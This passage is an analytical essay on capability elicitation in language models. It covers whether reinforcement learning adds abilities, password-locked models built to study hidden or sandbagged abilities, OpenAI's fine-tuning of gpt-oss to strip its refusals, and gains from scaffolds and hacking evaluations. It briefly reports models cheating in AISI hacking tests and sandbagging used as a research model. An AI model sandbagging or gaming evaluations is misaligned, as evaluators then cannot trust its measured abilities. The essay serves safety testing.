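Developers make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training adds abilities the base model lacked. They compared open models before and after the training, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right.

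With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, success with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more often, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

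*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short training came from learning to format answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

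Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on the output of a stronger one, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared a small mathematics model with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version solved clearly more problems however many attempts the models were given, so it had probably gained something from DeepSeek-R1. To add an ability this way, an outsider needs access to a model that already has it, and testers could look for the ability in that model.

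### What success within k attempts can show

A count of successes within k attempts can't show that a model would never succeed at a task. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts, its true success rate is probably below 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), but it may not be zero. Someone with a hundred thousand attempts and a good way to check the results might still succeed.

Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may have guessed them. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and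 the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing is almost impossible because a solution must pass a set of tests.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter standard that counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Under this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This result depends on an automatic verifier's judgement of the reasoning, whereas Yue and colleagues read the reasoning themselves, but only in a few dozen cases. Lucky answers may explain part of the base models' lead in mathematics, but that explanation doesn't apply to programming.

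Even a genuine success among 1,024 attempts may be of little use to someone who can't recognise it. Reinforcement learning makes success common, so that person no longer needs a way to check the attempts. This is a large practical gain for them, even if the trained model can do nothing that the base model could not.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

Researchers still disagree about how far these results extend. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one camp that sees only existing skills being amplified and another that reports large gains even when models are allowed many attempts at a task. The second camp's results often come from artificial tasks designed to separate basic skills from combinations of them.

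Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, gave an open model with 4 billion parameters a family of programming puzzles based on an old browser game. They had invented the notation, so the model could not have seen it in training. The model solved none of the puzzles within 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for a while before again rewarding only complete solutions. The share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Scoring only complete solutions can make such a rise look more sudden than it is, but it can't explain an improvement this large.

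Sun and colleagues also tested whether trained skills carry over to new problems, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can sharpen old skills or produce new ones, depending on how hard the task is and how the training is designed.

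*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) argues that reports of new abilities typically rely on restrictive training designs that guide the model towards known kinds of solution. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that models discover new strategies on their own. It is less reassuring about misuse, because someone who wants a model to acquire a particular skill can also guide it.

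Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the most detailed reply in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols according to fixed rules, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it wrote. On the two hardest groups of problems, the model failed in all 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning, but solved some problems within 16 attempts afterwards. It had learned to combine several permitted steps into a valid shortcut that it had never seen in pretraining.

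They repeated the experiment by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. Before training, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

In both experiments, though, the problems were hard mainly because of a length limit. The symbol model could write only 256 tokens, and the step-by-step solutions to the hardest problems were a few steps too long to fit. The training created a new method, but the base model might have solved the same problems step by step with a higher limit. In ordinary use, an attacker could often just pay for more tokens.

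Reinforcement learning also depends on the model having seen suitable examples in earlier training. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained their model mostly on isolated simplifying steps, with fewer chains of them, reinforcement learning never reliably produced the shortcuts. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar dependence. Models that had seen problems with two linked parts learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five, but models that knew the separate skills and had never seen them linked did not improve.

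Agents that use tools may gain more from reinforcement learning than models that only reason, because each tool result can change what they do next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 within 64 attempts per question, and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training problems reduced the total to 73.

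Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning enlarges what agents can do, but six changed questions are too few to prove it. If training had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems outside the training, the agent gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can easily happen by chance.

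The most common kind of gain is also the least surprising. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model give more often the answers it already gave occasionally, and a developer can look for those by sampling many times before release. Training with partial credit or on a stronger model's output can add abilities that may not show up even in a very large sample from the released model. These experiments don't settle what leading developers' training adds, because they used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

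### Models whose true ceiling is known

Nobody knows how well an ordinary model could perform on a task at its best, so a tester can't tell how much an elicitation method has missed. If researchers plant an ability in a model and hide it, they know its best possible performance and can see how close each method comes to it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that perform well when the prompt contains a password and about as badly as a much weaker model when it does not. They then fine-tuned these models without using the password, trying to reach the score the models get with it, which they treated as the ceiling. The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

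On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. The prompts for these questions already included a correctly answered example, but this did not recover the hidden performance without fine-tuning. On one long-answer task, explaining mistakes in code, however, performance improved after a few examples but stayed well below the ceiling, probably because the model could not closely imitate the reference explanations.

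Training on demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had given each subject a different password. A tester with good examples for only part of a dangerous field may therefore reveal more of a model's abilities in that field than the examples cover. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not locked did little to unlock the rest.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained far below its own full ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The same problem will become more common if models become more capable than the people who write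 their demonstrations.

A tester without good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if there is some way to recognise a good answer. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model performed so poorly that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It recovered nothing when the model's visible behaviour was random text. Li and Liu describe the same barrier, but here the researchers knew that the ability was there, which shows that a failed attempt at reinforcement learning is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

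### How far planted abilities resemble natural ones

The main worry about these experiments is that a planted ability may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. A password is a simple switch, whereas an ordinary model's performance may depend on its context in more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which probably made the ability easier to recover than it would be in an ordinary model. And the models' poor answers without the password were imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point.

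They tested one part of this worry on very small models, with 18 million parameters. Models trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that acquired it through later fine-tuning, but the number was still small. This suggests that the main results don't depend entirely on the lock being superficial, although tests on such small models can't establish how deeply an ability might be hidden in a large one.

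Later work has been less reassuring. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that prompting and further training easily unlock the abilities planted in earlier models, so a method's success on them may show only that the ability was poorly hidden. The paper describes models that resist both approaches better. It also requires evidence that the hidden knowledge is still there, because otherwise testers could be trying to recover something that the researchers had accidentally destroyed.

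*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that a very simple method, supplying the beginning of a model's reply, recovered part of its planted ability without any training or demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that their own models were poorly suited to judging prompting methods, because they had made no special effort to get the models to resist prompts.

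Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural cases for comparison. In one, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

The password experiments plant abilities that the right prompt could reveal, so they also can't show what a model might gain after release from new tools or from training on data that teaches it something new. Greenblatt and colleagues use translation to illustrate the difference between revealing an ability and adding to it. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to reveal that it knows French, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary supplies part of the ability.

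### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider both kinds of gain, since anyone can then train the model on anything. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests.

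They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not have built such a model from scratch. In this role, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals and then improve its skills in each field. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on security competition challenges, in which contestants break into a prepared system. They did not release the resulting models.

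In biology, the fine-tuned model scored much higher than the original on many tests, mostly because it could browse the web and answered questions the original had refused. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, then one of the company's strongest models, by one point on one measure and scored lower on all the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open rival, with browsing.

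Fine-tuning hardly helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Training on a stronger OpenAI model's successful solutions brought no improvement, in contrast to Yue and colleagues' distillation result. Choosing the best of several possible actions at each step added little. Without hints, every model scored zero on simulated networks, where an attack requires a sequence of steps. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. That many attempts may be feasible against a private copy of a program, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

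OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the models. Under its policy, a model is rated "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in biology or the equivalent level in hacking. Another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

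OpenAI's experiment is stronger evidence than an ordinary test before release, because the company tried both to elicit existing abilities and to add new ones, with better training methods than most attackers have. (Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats prompting and fine-tuning for a specific capability as separate methods of elicitation.) But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it could only try the methods available in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, their training data was limited, and their hacking examples included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also did no additional pretraining, which might have restored biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. One comparison suggests that more pretraining would not easily have raised the model's scores, since o4-mini, which had seen about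 twice as much biology-related data, did no better on the biology tests.

The hacking result is the most likely to go out of date. Many failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Fine-tuning on security challenges did not fix these weaknesses, but scaffolds have since made some agents more persistent, as the experiments with fresh copies of an agent showed. Someone could now combine the published weights, which OpenAI can't withdraw, with a scaffold that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

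Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models but did not fine-tune those models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. Their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk is therefore more cautious. They also warn against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them appearing to add much risk.

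By November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommended worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before any release of this kind. It asks developers to consider a range of possible modified models, including ones that outsiders make by merging the released model with others, and it says that current safeguards typically fail against such changes. OpenAI's tests covered only part of that range.

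## Released models that later did more than their first tests showed

Controlled experiments measure how much a scaffold or a larger budget can add when researchers look for gains, but not how often people have got more out of a released model than its first testers did. Finding that out requires case histories, which are hard to compare because each comes from a different group with its own starting point. Five questions make the comparison easier: whether the weights stayed the same, how long after release the gain came, how large it was and how much it cost, whether anyone had predicted it, and whether the first test was a serious attempt. We learn little about elicitation if the later result came from a new model, and almost any later result will look surprising if the first test was careless.

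### METR's test of o1

One of the most cited cases, described in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), happened before release. METR tested a copy of the reasoning model o1, saved earlier in training, on multi-step computer tasks. In a simple scaffold, this copy seemed to do worse than a model that was already public. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by selecting among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task, and better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public model that had done best in the simple scaffold.

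The weights did not change between the two tests, so the rise came from the scaffold. The comparison with Claude is less fair, because Claude stayed in the simple scaffold and might also have improved with six options per step. METR found the gain before OpenAI released o1, so it did not surprise outsiders. But an evaluator who had stopped after the first test would have reported that o1 was no better at such tasks than existing models.

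METR predicted that people could raise o1's score beyond the second result, but could not say by how much. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, which includes failures to use the available tools correctly. If an agent completes 40% of its tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious, fixing half of those spurious failures would raise its score to 61%, and fixing all of them would raise it to 82%.

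METR also did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Sharing that information would have removed some of this uncertainty.

According to METR's guidelines, a small team that already has the equipment and experience can hope to do a reasonable job of eliciting a model's capabilities within a month. METR warns that the result may still be too low if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a distinct failure, or too high if testers dismiss real failures as spurious. The 70% estimate may be too high for the second reason, since it depends on METR's judgement of which failures were spurious.

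### GPT-4o on a puzzle benchmark

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, had argued that large language models could not do this because they don't learn anything new while in use.

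About a month after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reported a score of 50% on the public test problems. GPT-4o wrote thousands of short programs for each puzzle, each implementing a guess at the hidden rule. Greenblatt kept the programs that gave the right output on every example and chose the answer by a vote among their outputs. This check was imperfect, since a program can fit all the examples and still implement the wrong rule.

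Greenblatt also showed GPT-4o the output of the 12 most promising programs for each puzzle and asked it to correct the programs.

| Method | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus corrections | about 8,200 | 50% |

The score therefore rose from 25% to 50% with the same weights. People more often quote a rise from 34% to 50%, but the 34% was an earlier record on a similar set of puzzles. The systems behind earlier results had used less than a thousandth as much computation per puzzle, and Greenblatt points out that they might also have improved with more.

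The work took about six days, and only part of the gain was foreseeable. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, so anyone with the first few results could have estimated the gain from adding more. Going from 34% with 2,048 programs to 50% would take a little over five doublings, or roughly 80,000 programs. Greenblatt estimated 100,000. Corrections produced the same gain with about 3,000 extra programs, because they fixed around a fifth of the puzzles that were still wrong. Greenblatt was surprised at how much they helped.

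Chollet's argument implied that language models would not achieve this result. Greenblatt tried because his colleague Buck Shlegeris suspected that they could beat the existing record. Neither Chollet nor Shlegeris had made a numerical prediction.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives Greenblatt's score as 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle. At 3 points per doubling of programs, the smaller number could account for about 6 points of the 7-point shortfall, although different puzzles and chance may also have contributed. Greenblatt had tested on only 100 puzzles, with a standard error of 5 points. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the best verified score on the same leaderboard had reached 53.6% by December 2024. Because entrants could use any commercial model, that rise is not evidence about GPT-4o.

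A person who had studied the puzzles designed the whole procedure and arguably deserves much of the credit. This hardly matters for misuse, because an attacker can also study a task and design a procedure for it. The method's need for examples to check the programs against matters more, because few dangerous tasks come with such examples. Greenblatt accepts that heavy elicitation on ARC-AGI might not carry over to more realistic work.

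### A scaffold ready within two days

Poetiq, a small AI company, provides the clearest case of a gain after release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had published results on ARC-AGI by 18 November 2025. Two days later, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Poetiq announced preliminary results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. ARC Prize later verified a score of 54%.

The scaffold improved Gemini 3 Pro's score without changing the model's weights. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model at the time, with 37.6%, so Gemini 3 Pro by itself must have scored less. The scaffold therefore added at least 16 percentage points. It cost about $30 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5.

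Google's own attempt, Gemini 3 Deep Think, reasons for much longer and scored 45% at $77 per puzzle. Poetiq, an outside company, scored 9 points higher at 40% of the price. Goemans and colleagues cite Poetiq when they say that a developer may not find the best scaffold before release, which was true on this benchmark.

The short delay makes the case less alarming, because Poetiq could hardly have designed and tuned the system in two days and had presumably built most of it around earlier models. Google could have measured the gain before release if it had had access to the scaffold. The scaffold also worked with later models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Poetiq said needed no special adjustments. That was Poetiq's own figure and did not come from the official set. A developer that runs existing scaffolds on each new model would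 catch many gains of this sort, but only on tasks that already have a scaffold. One observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might be of little use elsewhere.

New models soon overtake gains from scaffolds. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on the original benchmark for about 50 cents per puzzle, with no special scaffold. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had cost $200 per puzzle to reach the same score. Gemini 3 Pro also scored far higher than earlier purpose-built agents on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq then added its scaffold to the new model and raised the record again. Because scaffolds and new models have alternately raised the record, the highest score at any moment is weak evidence of which contributed more.

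### Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a scaffold in which a public model writes a proof, checks it for errors and revises it. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scaffold solved five of the six 2025 problems within weeks of the contest, about four months after the model first became available.

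| Model | Reported accuracy before | Accuracy in the scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% | 54 points |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 85.7% | 64 points |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% | 48 points |

These are the largest gains of any of the harmless cases, even though the starting scores already included a method that spent extra computation to improve the answers. The paper presents its results as evidence that the models had the mathematical ability but needed the checking and revising to turn it into rigorous proofs. The same scaffold worked for models from three companies, which supports this interpretation because its success is unlikely to depend on a quirk of any one of them.

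With only six problems, however, one more or one fewer solution would change the score by about 17 percentage points. Google and xAI released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 before the contest, so the solutions could not have been in either model's training data. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its result is weaker evidence.

The gain also fits the pattern that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, since mathematical proofs are somewhat easier to check than to write. Someone who knew this in the spring of 2025 could have predicted an improvement, though a prediction of 50 points would have been much harder to defend.

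The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Same weights? | When | Gain | Effort or price | Predicted? | Was the first test serious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 in METR's tests | Yes, but an early copy | Before release | From below a public model to a two-hour human level | Slight changes to a scaffold | Further gains yes, their size no | No, a simple baseline |
| GPT-4o on ARC-AGI | Yes | About a month after release | 25 points | Six days, about 8,200 programs per puzzle | Sampling yes, corrections no | No, the first step of the same project |
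| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's scaffold | Yes | Two days after | At least 16 points | $30 per puzzle | Foreseeable for anyone with the scaffold | Yes, Google had a long-reasoning version |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the IMO | Yes | About four months after | 54 points | Repeated checking and revision | Direction perhaps, size no | Yes, it used extra computation |

All four gains came quickly, and none needed rare resources. In three of them, the scaffold had some way to check its work, and METR's scaffold chose among alternatives at each step. A tester who tried both methods on every model would have found at least part of each gain.

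### Early hacking scores

Early tests of hacking ability were usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI gave o1 more than a hundred of these, with 12 attempts at each and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 46% of the high-school-level challenges, 13% of the college-level ones and 13% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI rated its hacking risk as low.

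Some evidence suggests that these scores understated the model. OpenAI's earlier preview version did better at every level, with 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed most of the difference to the preview version's better instruction-following. If so, the test partly measured how well each model followed directions. The open model that Wei, Stroebl and colleagues later used in their $36 experiment solved 58% of a different set of high-school challenges at the first attempt, although few people would have called it a better reasoner than o1. This comparison is only suggestive because the sets may differ in difficulty.

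The blogger thezvi wrote in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that o1 did so unreasonably badly on many of OpenAI's tests that they could not be taken seriously as assessments of its abilities. That goes further than the evidence, because a surprisingly low score can still be roughly right. OpenAI itself had described its results as a lower bound and said that watching how people use a model after release was an important way to learn what it can do.

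To find out how much o1's testers missed, someone would have to rerun the same challenges using o1 with a better agent. The rise in hacking scores since 2024 doesn't measure this, because it comes from newer models on newer challenges, though people often describe it as if it did.

### Two systems built for hacking

Google's Big Sleep and the scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code are the best-known examples of people turning a general model into a hacking system. Goemans and colleagues use both to argue that scaffolds can extend a model's abilities well beyond what its developer would expect. Both case histories are incomplete because neither includes a score for the same model on the same targets without the scaffold.

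Big Sleep is also an awkward example of a surprise, since a model developer built it. It suggests that a developer willing to build a specialised system can discover abilities that a general test would miss. Outsiders have since built systems to find software flaws automatically, and their work gives the argument from elicitation more support. Goemans and colleagues cite several of these outsiders, some of whom had few resources.

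The Claude Code campaign is closer to the danger that worries regulators, because a hostile group added its own software to a commercial product. The group probably left the weights unchanged. But skilled hackers might have managed much of the work without AI, and the public evidence doesn't show how much the model, the scaffold and the people each contributed. The campaign is therefore poor evidence of how far Anthropic's tests had underestimated the model, though it is good evidence that states will invest in scaffolds for attacks.

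### Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed

In April 2026, the largest recorded change came from a new model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated company network that AISI had built and used in earlier experiments on token budgets. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network completely, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

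AISI's earlier results allow a comparison between the effects of a larger token budget and a new model. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and 16 in the later test with up to 100 million. The larger budget added about six steps with the same weights, and switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview added another six. However, only Mythos Preview ever reached the end. Later steps may be harder than earlier ones, so six steps near the end could be a greater advance than six near the beginning.

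OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the next model to finish the network, was also new. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's finding that it had reached a similar level to Claude Mythos. AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision.

Open models have been catching up, but AISI has not shown that scaffolds have closed the gap with Mythos Preview. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, another open model, trailed the leading American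 models.

A weaker model in a good scaffold might still reproduce particular results, but claims that one has done so need careful reading. Once somebody has published a software flaw, a tester knows which part of the program to look at. A small model that recognises the flaw in a short extract has done far less than a model that found it in a large program with no hint. A small model can also seem successful by flagging almost everything as a flaw, so false alarms matter as much as correct findings. A convincing test would give the weaker model the whole program, no hints and a realistic way to tell true findings from false ones. Passing it would be serious evidence of an elicitation overhang in models that anyone can download.

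### The Zero Energy network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built harder networks after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

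| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before in its networks.

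The jump here came from the change of model, since AISI ran the older and newer models on the same network and did not give an old model a better scaffold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp rise between the same two generations in separate tests. Success on its easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard challenges from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. On a test of complete attacks, from planning to recovering from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

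Based on Irregular's figures, a move from no successes to a perfect record probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because errors compound over a long attack. If an attack needed 30 independent steps, a model with 90% reliability per step would succeed 4% of the time, and one with 99.5% would succeed 86% of the time. In a few attempts each, the first model could easily fail every time and the second succeed nearly every time. The change still matters in practice, because defenders care whether the intruder gets in.

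The test also made the attack easier than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team watching, that OpenAI's safeguards were off, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions limit what the result shows about attacks on real companies through the public version of the model. They matter less for comparing the two generations, if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages.

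GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a lower bound on its ability, and a larger budget or a better scaffold might yet get it through Zero Energy. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that doubling the number of turns on a hard hacking test, from 300 to 600, narrowed the gap between two of its models, so some of the gap between Sol and Astra may also reflect the test conditions. But a better scaffold would have to make a very large difference to take Sol from no successes to a reliable attack. Since two sets of tests agree, the simplest explanation is that Astra is much better at hacking.

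Safety testing gave warning of the jump before release, as it should. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra because of the hacking abilities it had shown in safety tests. OpenAI said at the time that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

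The people who built the network were still surprised. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's forecasts had been falling behind for a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projections.

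This surprise concerns new models, so it supports the argument from elicitation only indirectly. AISI's results can't show whether Astra improved because it was larger or because OpenAI trained it better after pretraining, so they don't clearly support the argument from scale. They do show that the most striking recent rise in a dangerous capability came with new weights, and that OpenAI could measure much of that rise before anyone else had the model.

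### Why published cases are a poor sample

Counting cases like these is an unreliable way to estimate how often released models surprise their developers, because people publish a scaffold when it raises a score and usually drop it when it doesn't. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to that year's competition. The top entry scored 24%, and few people outside the competition will hear about the rest. Competitions record how many people tried, but nobody knows how many engineers worked on a scaffold for GPT-4o and gained nothing.

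Selecting the best result can also make useless methods look good. Suppose 20 teams each try a scaffold that has no effect, and each measures its score with a standard error of 5 points, as in Greenblatt's test. The best of the 20 will, on average, appear to gain about 9 points by chance. This could explain many smaller announced gains, but not those on the Olympiad problems. A second measurement on new tasks, such as ARC Prize's verification of Poetiq's score, removes most of this error.

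False successes also make gains after release look larger than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut through a test can appear to have gained an ability, and a stronger scaffold may simply give it more chances to find shortcuts.

The record also leaves out some real gains. Criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to publish their scaffolds. The developer had some chance of noticing the Claude Code campaign because it ran on a commercial service, but would have no such chance with a group running a downloaded model on its own machines. Once a better model is available, few people spend six days on the previous one, so gains that would take a year of work on the same weights may never appear in the record. The short delays in the harmless cases may therefore reflect when people stop trying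 more than how soon a model's hidden abilities run out.

The evidence is weakest on whether anyone could have foreseen a gain, because people rarely write down what they expect before they try. Greenblatt did so for further work on GPT-4o, giving a 70% chance that three leading engineers with a year, $10 million of computing, and permission to fine-tune the model could bring it above the level of typical online workers on ARC-AGI. He gave only a 35% chance that they could reach a score of 85%. These forecasts will probably go untested, because newer models now do better for less money.

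## Attempts to forecast the gains

Greenblatt gave odds on what further work with GPT-4o would achieve, but only for one set of puzzles. Other researchers have built general methods for predicting what people will get models to do, and some of their predictions can now be checked. The results matter for the argument from elicitation, because an ability is unforeseeable only if reasonable attempts to predict it fail.

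### Agent scores under weak and strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how well leading models would perform as agents over the following two years. They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best published scaffolds, because the two already gave very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults checked for quality by people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with their own scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

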